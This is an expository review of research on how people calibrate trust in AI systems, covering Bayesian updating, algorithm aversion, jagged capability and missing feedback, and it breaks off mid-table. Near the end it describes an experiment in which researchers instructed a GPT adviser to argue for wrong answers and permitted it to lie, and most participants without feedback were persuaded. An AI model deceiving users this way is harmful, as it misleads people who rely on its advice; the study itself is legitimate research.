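To find the weight of each person's prior, the researchers asked participants before each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and what they would believe if it were wrong. Under the formula, the gap between the two replies is 1 ÷ (*n*₀ + 1), so a gap of 9 points implies a weight of about 10, and a gap of 20 points implies a weight of 4. This gave each participant a personal benchmark.

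Participants' trust moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the Bayesian benchmark. The main estimate was 0.52, where 1 would be full Bayesian updating, and alternative analyses gave 0.47 to 0.49. Psychologists call this pattern conservatism and have observed it since the 1960s in experiments that did not involve AI.

The benchmark came from participants' own hypothetical replies, so the result means roughly that people changed their minds half as much as they had said they would. They may have ignored some of the evidence or overestimated how much a single answer would sway them.

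The figure of one half may also be too low. Replies to hypothetical questions are noisy, and noise in the benchmark would pull the estimate below 1 even if everyone updated perfectly. The main analysis also used only 3,430 updates, compared with 6,560 in the most inclusive version, because many replies failed the researchers' consistency checks. Still, Kovach and colleagues cite independent evidence of under-reaction from a study in which radiologists gave too little weight to an AI system's advice about X-rays, although that study concerned beliefs about the patient rather than about the AI.

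Slow learning matters most when the starting estimate is badly wrong. Suppose a user starts the grammar task at 70% with a weight of 10, and the assistant gets three of its ten answers right. The benchmark ends at 50% and the half-speed user at 60%, while the assistant's real accuracy is 30%. Of the half-speed user's remaining 30-point error, 10 points come from learning slowly and 20 from starting out fairly sure of a number that was far too high.

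### What carries over to the next task

Participants' experience of one task affected their expectations of the next. In Biswas and colleagues' main analysis, people who finished a task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next one about 3 points higher. A simpler analysis gave about 4 points. The kind of task hardly mattered by comparison. After the researchers accounted for the previous estimate, starting estimates for grammar, travel and pictures differed by less than 3 points, which could easily be chance.

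The researchers call this irrational because accuracy on grammar doesn't predict accuracy on pictures. That was true of their scripted assistant, but participants couldn't have known that. A reasonable person who has just seen a product fail at one job may suspect that it is a poor product. Some carry-over therefore seems sensible to me in principle, though it is harder to say how much.

The size of the carry-over is uncertain because some people rate everything generously. They would give high estimates at the end of one task and the start of the next even if they had learned nothing. Differences between people are large: each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation went with a starting estimate 8.4 points higher. When the researchers compared participants only with themselves, a 10-point difference carried over as 0.4 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.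 But that method probably understates carry-over when there are only two transitions per person. Someone who happens to start the second task with a high estimate will tend to finish it with one too, and will then seem to have lowered their expectations for the third.

The assistant's actual accuracy gives a cleaner test of carry-over because the researchers randomized the order of the tasks, so generous raters were no more likely than others to have just seen the assistant do well. Each 10 points of accuracy on the previous task raised the next starting estimate by about 0.9 points. Someone who had just seen the assistant get 90% of the picture questions right would start about 5 points higher than someone who had just seen it get 30% of the grammar questions right. So a system's performance on one task has a modest effect on what people expect from it on another.

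### From belief to delegation

People delegated more decisions when they thought the AI was accurate and fewer when they were confident in themselves. By Biswas and colleagues' estimates, if a participant had a 50% chance of delegating, a 10-point increase in their belief in the AI would raise that chance to about 55%, and a 10-point increase in self-confidence would lower it to about 46%.

These effects nearly cancel out, which is what we would expect if people delegate based on how much better they think the system is than they are. Biswas and colleagues conclude that belief in the AI matters more than self-confidence, but the two estimates are too close, given their margins of error, to show this. Self-confidence had no clear effect on delegation in the first trial of a task, before participants had seen any results.

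Belief in the AI's accuracy and self-confidence did not fully explain why participants delegated. At the same stated belief in the AI's accuracy, the odds of delegation were more than twice as high for travel as for grammar, and more than three times as high for pictures as for grammar. Planning a trip takes more work than judging a sentence, so some participants may have delegated it to save effort.

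### Why people drop an algorithm after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), the paper that gave the phenomenon its name, reported that people can abandon an algorithm after a short look at its results. This is surprising if people revise their beliefs so slowly.

In the first experiment, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer and predicted how well applicants would rank as students. One group first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model along with the true results. A second group made 15 forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all of the next ten applicants. They earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentile points of the truth.

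The model made better forecasts than the participants, but people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it. This happened in all four experiments that compared people who had seen the model's results with people who hadn't. Two of these used a different task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers, in which people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both the model's forecasts and the human ones saw the model do better. Even they chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in one experiment.

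The confidence ratings from the first experiment, on a scale from 1 to 5, help to explain the choice.

| What participants had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own results | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's results | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

After 15 forecasts, confidence in the model had fallen by 0.55, about a seventh of the scale, among people who saw only its results. The drop was modest, and anyone who had expected a sophisticated model to be accurate had good reason to think less of it, because it came within five percentile points of the right answer less than a fifth of the time. The participants did even worse, but seeing their own errors did not reliably lower their confidence in themselves.

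Even a modest, gradual loss of confidence in a system can suddenly change people's choices if it removes the system's narrow lead over the alternative. Without seeing any results, people rated the model 0.34 points above themselves. After seeing both sets of results, they rated the two about equally, and most people who were equally confident in both chose the human.

How people were asked to choose probably mattered too. Biswas and colleagues let people decide again on every trial, so a small doubt could lead to slightly less delegation, while Dietvorst and colleagues made people hand over all ten forecasts or none. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. People were also more willing to bet on the model's forecasts over another participant's than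 over their own, although these results come from separate experiments. Some of the aversion may be reluctance to give up one's own judgement.

So the two findings are compatible. The 2015 paper's experiments show that people held the model's errors against it more than they held their own against themselves. Biswas and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that a few errors can reduce trust by more than Bayes' rule would justify, but the experiments could not show that, because no participant estimated the model's accuracy both before and after seeing results. Even the role of confidence is somewhat uncertain, since participants rated their confidence after making their choice and may have adjusted the ratings to justify that choice.

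People could produce these results without disliking algorithms in general, and such a dislike does not appear in every setting. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they knew about the source. The participants did not systematically favour the human answers.

### Trust settles in line with accuracy

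People learn which systems are better once they have seen enough results. Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?*, asked 30 people to inspect drinking glasses in a simulated factory. A warning light indicated whether each glass was faulty, and participants had no other information when they decided to pass or examine it. They then saw the glass, rated their trust in the system and estimated its accuracy. Each person completed 30 trials with each of seven systems, whose accuracies ranged from 30% to 90%.

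After one trial, participants trusted all seven systems about equally. By the fifth, their average trust ratings were in the same order as the systems' accuracies, and by about the 25th the ratings had stopped changing. Participants estimated the accuracy of the three best systems well. They were off by more than 10 points for the worst ones, but still ranked them correctly.

Trust rose for systems that were right more than about 70% of the time and fell for those that were right less often. *User Trust Dynamics* (Yu, Conway and colleagues, 2017) reported an earlier experiment with 21 people and put the threshold between 70% and 80%. Both papers recommend that designers take note of the threshold, but it is probably not a fixed property of human trust. Under the Bayesian formula, a user's estimate rises on average when the system is more accurate than the user expected, and falls when it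 is less accurate. A threshold of 70% may mean that participants initially expected about 70% accuracy. People who expected near perfection would lose trust in a system that was right 90% of the time.

Trust scores also depend on which systems are compared. *Do I Trust a Machine?* (Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, 2018), a chapter that appears to use the 2017 data, reports that trust in the 70% system fell to 0.33. This does not mean that people trusted it a third of the time, because the researchers rescaled each person's ratings so that 0 was the lowest they gave any system and 1 the highest. The 70% system was the worst of the four in that experiment, so it was likely to score near the bottom.

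Participants were much better at estimating accuracy than at acting on their estimates. In the 2019 experiment, the share of decisions in which they followed the system was roughly

reliance = 0.52 + 0.47 × perceived accuracy

People who thought a system was right 80% of the time followed it in about 90% of cases. With no other information, they should have followed it every time, because overriding it at random mostly discards right answers. People who thought a system was right 30% of the time still followed it in about two-thirds of cases, even though doing the opposite would have made them right 70% of the time.

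Participants also overestimated how many correct decisions they had made when they worked with the three best systems. This may be why they kept overriding those systems, although no real money was at stake and some participants may just have been experimenting.

### Early errors and runs of errors

In the 2017 experiment, one failure lowered trust by 0.17 on the rescaled 0-to-1 measure, two in a row lowered it by 0.32, and three by 0.58. Four or five successes in a row raised it by only about 0.20. Yu and colleagues conclude that trust is easier to destroy than to build.

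The benchmark predicts much of this. For someone who starts at 70% with a weight of 10, four right answers add 8.6 points and one wrong answer takes away 6.4, so under the benchmark, too, it takes several successes to make up for a failure. The third failure is harder to explain. Trust fell by a further 0.26 after it, more than after either of the first two, but under the formula each failure in a run should lower trust a little less than the one before. People may have taken three failures in a row as a sign that the system had broken down, in which case they would have been right to stop assuming a fixed accuracy. But runs of three were uncommon, and the sample was small.

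Failures also reduce trust more when users have high expectations. The 2018 chapter describes the "perfect automation schema", a term from earlier research for the unrealistic belief that machines hardly ever fail, which would explain why some people's trust in machines collapses. Part of that collapse follows from the larger gap between what these users expected and the error they saw. With a prior weight of 10, a first error lowers expected accuracy by 8.6 points for a user who expected 95%, but by only 5.5 points for a user who expected 60%.

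Failures reduced trust less as participants gained experience with a system, again as the formula predicts. But this doesn't show that early errors do lasting harm. In the 2019 paper, Yu and colleagues suggest that the first five trials affect how trust develops later, but they did not compare equally accurate systems that failed early with ones that failed late.

Research is mixed on whether early or late evidence influences people more. Biswas and colleagues cite Hogarth and Einhorn's (1992) finding that people sometimes give too much weight to early evidence and sometimes to late evidence. They also cite studies by Nourani and colleagues in which first impressions of an AI system influenced later reliance, and one by Tolmeijer and colleagues in which people's views kept changing after the first impression. In Schreiner and colleagues' study of ambiguous scientific evidence, people often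 gave the latest result the most weight. This is reasonable with a chatbot whose maker updates it every few months, but it would be a mistake with a system that never changes.

Early errors could also have a lasting effect on people who update perfectly, because they may stop using the system. Suppose the user who starts at 70% with a weight of 10 will leave if their estimate drops below 50%. If five wrong answers come first, they leave at 46.7% and never see the five right answers that would have raised their estimate to 60%. If the right answers come first, their estimate rises to 80% and then falls to 60%, so they stay. The experiments by Yu and Biswas and their colleagues could not detect this effect, because participants saw every result whether or not they relied on the system.

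### When one system's errors affect trust in others

People can also carry distrust from one AI system to another. Biswas and colleagues describe work by Richardson and colleagues (2024) in which participants used several algorithms for different prediction tasks. When one algorithm performed badly, participants became less willing to use the others, even though the algorithms were unrelated. Richardson and colleagues attribute this "one bad apple" effect partly to a loss of belief that people and AI can work well together.

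Manoli and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect for moral judgements. After seeing one AI system behave harmfully, participants trusted AI systems in general less, and they generalized more from one AI to all AIs than from one person to all people.

Whether it is a mistake to distrust one AI system because another made an error depends on what the systems have in common. Two chatbots built on the same model are likely to share faults, so an error by one is some evidence about the other. It is much weaker evidence about a route planner from another company. People who know little about how the products work can't easily tell these cases apart, and may judge all AI systems by a single track record.

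The factory experiments are only a weak test of this. Yu and colleagues told participants that each system was different, and in their 2017 study average trust in the three imperfect systems started at about the same level. But participants used the systems in random order, so any distrust left over from a bad system would have been spread evenly across the averages. To detect it, the researchers would have had to compare trust in the same system between people who had used a good one before it and people who had used a bad one.

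## What users infer from an error on an easy or a hard task

The Bayesian formula that Biswas and colleagues use counts every wrong answer equally, but most people don't. If one person misspells "cat" and another misspells "chrysanthemum", we expect the first to do worse on other words too. This way of judging works well with people but can mislead us about AI systems, which often fail on tasks that people find easy and succeed on tasks that people find hard.

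Researchers call this uneven capability "jaggedness", or the jagged frontier. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes leading AI models as reaching expert level on many challenging tasks while failing at others that most people find simple. An early version of ChatGPT could pass a business school exam but miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Developers tend to fix famous failures like this one, but others remain. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks while AI agents' scores on software tests rise sharply. However, that compares different systems rather than the strengths and weaknesses of one system.

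An AI system's uneven performance is a problem for users mainly when they can't tell which tasks it does badly. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, points out that a system can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if its reliability varies from task to task in ways that are hard to infer. He cites a 2023 field experiment in which management consultants did better with AI on some realistic tasks and worse on others that looked similar.

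### Why an easy failure counts for more

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) describes the usual way of judging people as an "ability model", in which each person has a single level of ability in a subject and each task has a level of difficulty. People with more ability succeed more often, and everyone succeeds less often on harder tasks. So succeeding at a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than succeeding at an easy one, and failing at an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing at a hard one. Testing agencies use models of this kind to score school exams.

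Suppose a user thinks a system is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong system would correctly answer 96% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, and a weak system would correctly answer 80% and 20%. Bayes' rule then gives the following beliefs after one answer.

| What the user sees | Chance that the system is strong | Expected success on another hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 40% |
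| Right answer, easy question | 55% | 42% |
| Right answer, hard question | 75% | 50% |
| Wrong answer, hard question | 33% | 33% |
| Wrong answer, easy question | 17% | 27% |

The calculation is sound if easy questions are also easy for the system. Dreyfuss and Raux propose that people partly assume this, and call the assumption "human projection":

perceived difficulty for AI = *λ* × difficulty for people + (1 − *λ*) × actual difficulty for AI

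Here *λ* ranges from 0, for someone who sees the AI's strengths and weaknesses accurately, to 1, for someone who judges difficulty entirely by human standards.

People's skills are uneven too, but people often notice their weaknesses and work around them. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) gives the example of a student who works harder after a bad mark. It argues that current AI models lack much of this self-correction, along with other abilities that underlie human performance, and that our intuitions are therefore badly wrong about how the models' behaviour carries over from one task to another.

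### Predicting ChatGPT's answers to maths problems

To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people did not predict an AI system's performance. They collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school maths test and gave them to adults online. They defined a problem's difficulty as the percentage of people who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed on about a fifth of the problems, whether they were easy or hard for people.

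The researchers then paid people for accurate predictions. One group of 911 predicted whether ChatGPT had solved each of ten problems, and another group of 222 made the same predictions about a randomly chosen person. Neither group knew about the other.

On average, participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of being right, which was close to its actual accuracy. But they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones, expecting it to get about 90% of the easiest right and 65% of the hardest. For every 10-point increase in how hard the problems were for people, their predictions fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and 7 for a person.

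The gentler slope for ChatGPT could mean that people only partly project human difficulty onto AI. It could also mean that they think AI is very good at maths, since a very able person would find most of the problems easy. Dreyfuss and Raux favour the second explanation, because the most optimistic tenth of participants in the human group produced a slope almost as gentle. But this comparison is weak evidence, because anyone who gives high estimates throughout will produce a fairly gentle slope.

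Another part of the experiment tested how people learn from a single result. About 810 participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving one hard problem, saw its real answer to a different problem, and then revised their estimate. The regression results imply that a success on a hard problem raised the estimate by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, and that a failure on an easy problem lowered it by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. These differences were larger, about 16 and 11 points, among participants who judged another person.

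People treated failures on easy tasks as more informative than failures on hard ones, but the difference between easy and hard successes was larger. A user who watches a chatbot solve a hard problem may then trust it too much on easier ones, which may matter more in practice than losing trust in it over a mistake on an easy task.

The participants may have been reasonable. Nobody had told them that ChatGPT's results were unrelated to human difficulty, and without that information it is sensible to expect a machine to do worse on maths that people find harder. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection an error. Someone who ignored human difficulty and learned about each task separately would avoid the false inferences but might take much longer to discover that a system was useful. Dreyfuss and Raux also say that their results for one older model don't show how human and AI difficulty are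 related in general.

### Using AI for everything or for nothing

If people think of ability as a single quantity, they should find it hard to settle on using AI for some tasks and humans for others. Suppose a manager tries an AI system on hard tasks and sees it do better than the staff. Under full projection, the manager concludes that the system is more able overall and must also be better at the easy tasks. If the system does worse than the staff on the tasks where the manager tries it, the manager stops using it altogether. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that partial use is never stable in their model when *λ* is 1, even when it would give the best results. Never using the AI is always stable, because a manager who doesn't use it never sees evidence that it would help.

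They tested this with two sets of the maths problems. People got 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set right, while the AI got 66% of each. Participants made 60 practice decisions, each time giving a problem to a person or the AI and learning whether the one they chose got it right. They then decided who should do ten more problems from each set. The best plan was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI, which would get an average of 14.4 out of 20 right. Using the AI for everything would get 13.2, and using people for everything 10.1.

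The researchers also varied how human the AI seemed. Half of the participants worked with an AI named "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and displayed its answers as if typing them. The others worked with a "black box", which the instructions avoided describing as if it were a person.

| | "Morgan" (59 people) | "Black box" (58 people) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI for everything | 34% | 15% | 0.016 |
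| Made the best choice | 55% | 73% | 0.046 |

These results come from a second sample. In the first, with groups of 150 and 159 people, the black box also reduced the share who used AI for everything, but it did not increase the share who made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux thought that many participants had misjudged which set was harder for people, so they repeated the experiment with the sets labelled "grade school" and "high school". The drop in using AI for everything therefore has better support than the rise in best choices, which appeared only after the labels were added and was only narrowly significant.

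The plainer description also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI. Lower expectations alone don't seem to explain the difference in full use, which remained about the same after the researchers accounted for them. In the black-box group, people's final estimates of the AI's success on easy and hard problems were also uncorrelated, as we would expect if they had stopped thinking of ability as one quantity.

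Even with Morgan, most participants settled on the mixed plan, which the model rules out for people who project fully. So most people don't seem to project fully, at least when someone has sorted the tasks for them and they see the result of every choice. Those who used the AI for everything lost only about one answer in 20 by doing so, so they had little reason to reconsider.

### Useless answers from a parenting chatbot

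Most chatbot users don't have a maths score to judge by, but they can notice whether a sensible person might make the same mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question against a collection of prepared answers that staff have checked. When it fails, it usually gives a good answer to a different question.

The researchers searched about 2,200 real conversations for pairs of users who had asked the same thing in different words and whom Dewey had misunderstood. For example, one user who asked for the best brand of car seat might get advice on where to install one, and another might get advice on brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but it is easier to imagine a person making the first mistake. Separate groups of parents rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable human would be to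 make the same mistake. In five pairs, the answers were equally useless, but one misunderstanding seemed clearly more reasonable than the other.

The main experiment involved 905 parents and expectant parents. Everyone saw Dewey give the same three helpful answers and then fail twice; 451 people saw the more reasonable failures and 454 saw the less reasonable ones. After the less reasonable failures, people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell by 80% more, and their trust by 75% more, than after the more reasonable ones. People who saw the less reasonable failures were also less likely to choose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles (39% against 49%, *p* = 0.005).

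In the next three weeks, 1.3% of the people who had seen unreasonable failures used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the others (*p* = 0.045). This result is fragile because those percentages represent only about 6 and 15 people. The choice of link is better evidence, although it too came from people at the end of a paid survey rather than from parents who had gone looking for help.

Dreyfuss and Raux consider the stronger reaction misguided because Dewey is accurate overall and an odd misunderstanding is weaker evidence of its ability than it would be of a person's. The reaction may also be the wrong way round, since a more reasonable misunderstanding could be harder to notice and therefore more likely to mislead. A parent who asks about car seats and reads about baby food can see at once that the system has misunderstood, and is unlikely to suspect it of deception. The experiment did not test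 whether reasonable misunderstandings mislead people more, because all the failures were plainly useless.

The same concern applies to Raux's suggestion, in the interview *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (Zaino, 2025), that developers who train AI with human ratings should consider what people infer from each mistake as well as how good the answers are. This training could make a system's failures closer to what people expect, and so easier for users to predict. But it could also remove the obvious mistakes and leave the plausible ones, and users would then trust the system more without better reason to.

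### Which questions people connect

People don't generalise from every answer they see. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied when seeing a model's answer to one question changes how people expect it to answer another. They use the term "human generalization function" for the rule that turns an observed answer into a belief about how the model will answer a new question.

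In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The second model is better because it can answer everything the first can and more. But a user who sees it solve multivariable calculus may give it all three kinds of problem, while using the first only for arithmetic. If the user gives the second model equal numbers of each kind, it gets a third of them wrong, while the first model gets none wrong.

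The researchers took 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models, covering subjects such as law, mathematics and logical puzzles. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer one question correctly, saw a model's answer to another question, and could then revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, they left their estimate unchanged. This fits Biswas and colleagues' finding that experience carries over only modestly between unrelated tasks.

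Random pairs rarely changed people's minds, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that were more likely to do so. They retrained it after each of seven rounds and ended with 18,972 responses. The collection therefore contains many more changes of mind than randomly chosen questions would produce.

BERT also predicted new changes in belief fairly well. When shown a pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs and another pair that had not, it scored the first higher 81% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and a rule based only on whether the observed answer was right achieved 60%. People evidently generalise in similar ways, and much of the information needed to predict how they generalise is in the wording of the questions.

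Wrong answers changed beliefs more often than right ones. For random pairs, BERT predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour would barely change people's expectations about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer probably would change them. The ability model predicts this for an easy question, although Vafa and colleagues warn that such examples don't establish a general rule.

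They then asked how well these beliefs matched what eight language models could do. Let *y* be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if not, and let *b* be the user's belief that it will. The score for one question is

*y* × *b* + *α* × (1 − *y*) × (1 − *b*)

The researchers added up the scores and divided by the highest possible total. A larger *α* puts more weight on doubting the model when it is wrong. Each *α* corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when *b* is at least *α* ÷ (1 + *α*), so the threshold is 50% when *α* is 1 and 99% when *α* is 99.

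| Model | Score at 50% threshold | Score at 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.388 |
| StripedHyena Nous (7B) | 0.495 | 0.384 |
| Mistral Instruct (7B) | 0.517 | 0.384 |
| Llama-2 (13B) | 0.499 | 0.386 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 (turbo) | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored highest when both kinds of mistake mattered equally and lowest when wrong answers were penalized much more heavily. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence, leading people to use them for tasks at which the models fail.

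The table shows the reversal, but it is tiny. At the 99% threshold, the score is almost entirely users' average doubt about questions the model gets wrong. By these figures, users would have given both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of being right on those questions, with a difference of one or two points. The beliefs were also BERT's predictions rather than people's own, and the scores came from 500 sampled pairs.

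The score also largely leaves out how many questions each model gets wrong, because it is divided by the highest possible total. A user with GPT-4 would still have seen fewer wrong answers than a user with Alpaca on the same questions. So the finding is better evidence that users' beliefs failed to improve as models did than that weaker models were safer to use. Newer models have replaced all eight, and nobody can tell from these scores whether the gap has since grown or closed.

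### An experiment in which easy errors did not matter

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected errors on easy tasks to reduce people's use of an AI tool more than errors on hard tasks. They recruited 577 US adults and showed them ten attempts by a tool that turned written instructions into diagrams. The simplest diagrams had three boxes in a line, and the most complex had seven boxes and a fork. Each person saw one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

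Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves. They earned $0.50 if the tool produced the right diagram. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price, and only participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them.

| | Average bid |
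|---|---|
| One error in ten | $0.27 |
| Three errors in ten | $0.24 |
| Five errors in ten | $0.21 |
| Errors on easy tasks | $0.23 |
| Errors on hard tasks | $0.25 |

More errors clearly lowered the bids, though not by much. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, and cared only about average earnings, would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. People may have bid less than this because they doubted their own ability to write good instructions. The difference in bids between errors on easy tasks and errors on hard tasks was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.161), and it did not grow when people saw more errors.

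This conflicts with Dreyfuss and Raux's results, and with a 2022 study by Papenmeier and colleagues, which Anthis and colleagues cite. In that study, people thought a model was less accurate when it made mistakes on tasks described as easy. But the new experiment can't rule out a small effect, because its margin of error includes a difference of about three cents, which is as much as the bids fell with two additional errors.

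We might also expect similar bids even if people do project human difficulty onto AI, because everyone saw the same ten tasks. People who saw the tool fail on easy diagrams therefore also saw it succeed on hard ones. In the earlier example of a strong or weak system, the chance that the system is strong is 37.5% after an easy failure and a hard success, and it is the same after an easy success and a hard failure. More generally, in the simplest model that testing agencies use, only the number of right answers matters once everyone has taken the same test. Dreyfuss and Raux avoided this problem by showing each person a single maths answer, and by keeping the helpful answers the same in the parenting experiment.

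Participants also saw a summary of the tool's results, including its error rate, before they bid. This may have drawn their attention to how many errors the tool made and away from which tasks it got wrong.

Anthis and colleagues did find signs that easy errors matter in some ways or to some people. People's views of how useful AI is to them became less favourable after easy errors than after hard ones (*p* = 0.036 on a one-sided test). Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors bid less than those who saw five hard ones. This comparison was unplanned and one of dozens, but the result survived a correction for multiple comparisons. Perhaps people who follow AI have already learned to expect strange failures. If so, the results from 2023 may overstate how most users would react now.

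In the researchers' explanation, two things affect how people respond to uneven capability. "Alignment" is how well the tool's pattern of successes and failures matches what the user expected. "Clarity" is how certain the user is about what the tool can do. A calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but this doesn't bother people because its limits are obvious. Failing on the simplest diagrams is an odd pattern but easy to spot, especially because participants saw the tasks arranged roughly by difficulty.

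Someone using a chatbot for varied work rarely gets such a clear demonstration of where it fails. Anthis and colleagues expect a hidden pattern of errors to reduce reliance more than an odd but visible one. They propose testing this by making the pattern harder to see, for example by having the tool fail at random or when a label contains an unusual character. If they are right, developers could help users more by showing them where a tool fails than by making its errors resemble human ones.

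## What happens to trust when users cannot tell whether an answer was right

Participants in the experiments by Biswas, Yu and their colleagues learned the correct answer after every trial. People who consult a chatbot often don't find out whether its answer was right, because they tend to ask about things they don't know. They still form an opinion of the system, but they base it on their own judgment of each answer, so they count a wrong answer as a success if they don't notice the mistake.

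Suppose a system is right 60% of the time, and its user notices only a quarter of its mistakes and never doubts a right answer. The user will think 90% of the answers are right. If they started out expecting 70% accuracy and gave that expectation as much weight as ten observed answers, 20 new answers would raise their estimate to 83%, further from the true rate. If they were told whether each answer was right, the same 20 answers would lower their estimate to 63%.

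### Which tasks give feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) points out that feedback on AI advice may come late, may depend on many things besides the advice, or may never come. The table sorts some common tasks by these differences in feedback.

| Feedback | Examples | What the user can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and clear | Code that runs or crashes, arithmetic that a calculator can check | Whether the answer was right |
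| Delayed or confounded | Financial, dietary and career advice | How things turned out, but not how much the advice had to do with it |
| Absent | Disputed historical questions, what a friend meant by a remark | Only whether the answer seemed right |

When the result of advice is delayed, users find it hard to connect the two. Someone who follows a chatbot's diet for six months may not remember exactly what it recommended, and the chatbot's maker may have replaced the model by then.

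Results are confounded when they have several possible causes. Suppose an AI system's advice on a CV raises a job applicant's chance of an interview from 10% to 15%, a large improvement. Over 20 applications, the applicant would get an average of three interviews instead of two, and couldn't tell the difference from luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement with a standard statistical test, they would need to send nearly 700 applications with the advice and as many without it.

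Users can get different feedback from the same task, such as a translation into a language that only some of them can read. A programmer who checks only that a program runs without crashing will catch some errors but miss others, such as wrong figures in the output. Getting feedback often takes effort, as it did for the Edinburgh student who looked up ChatGPT's references.

People take AI advice even when they get little feedback on whether it was right. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) in which people had 20-minute conversations with an AI system and reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. But they don't necessarily accept such advice blindly. In an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026), also cited there, people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when it came with a bad justification. Nobody could tell them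 whether the advice was right, so they judged the reasons given for it. Judging the reasons helps people reject bad arguments, but a good argument can still persuade them of a wrong answer.

### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

People who get no feedback can also judge a system by how often it agrees with them. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) studied this in three randomized experiments. When participants knew nothing about a model's performance, their reliance on it depended on how often it agreed with them on cases they felt confident about. Agreement affected their reliance differently once they had information about the model's overall performance.

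Agreement is a reasonable guide for someone who knows the subject. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the user is right with probability *c*, the system is right with probability *q*, and their errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

chance of agreement = *c* × *q* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *q*)

If the user is right 90% of the time, a system that is always right will agree with them on 90% of questions, and one that is always wrong will agree on 10%. If the user is right only 55% of the time, the figures are 55% and 45%, and it would take many questions to tell the two systems apart. At 50%, users can't tell them apart by agreement at all. So people lose agreement as a guide on the subjects they know least about, where they are most likely to want help.

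Correcting a system's answers doesn't necessarily help people judge it either. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) reports three experiments in which users corrected a system's answers. Doing so lowered their trust and their estimates of its accuracy on tasks with an objectively correct answer, whether or not the system improved in response, but not on tasks that called for an opinion. Perhaps writing corrections makes people dwell on a system's errors, and they may not count a difference of opinion as an error.

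### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones and colleagues tested directly what people learn with and without feedback. They ran four experiments, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. One question, for example, asks which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward. (It moves forward.)

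Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The AI adviser was an OpenAI model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. They warned participants only that the adviser might not always be correct.

The adviser built a track record over the first four conversations, arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. Participants who received feedback learned the correct answer after each conversation.

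The table shows how many participants switched to the AI adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. A dash means the experiment had no such group.

| Experiment | Feedback | Average confidence beforehand | Adviser right in all four earlier conversations | Right in two | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
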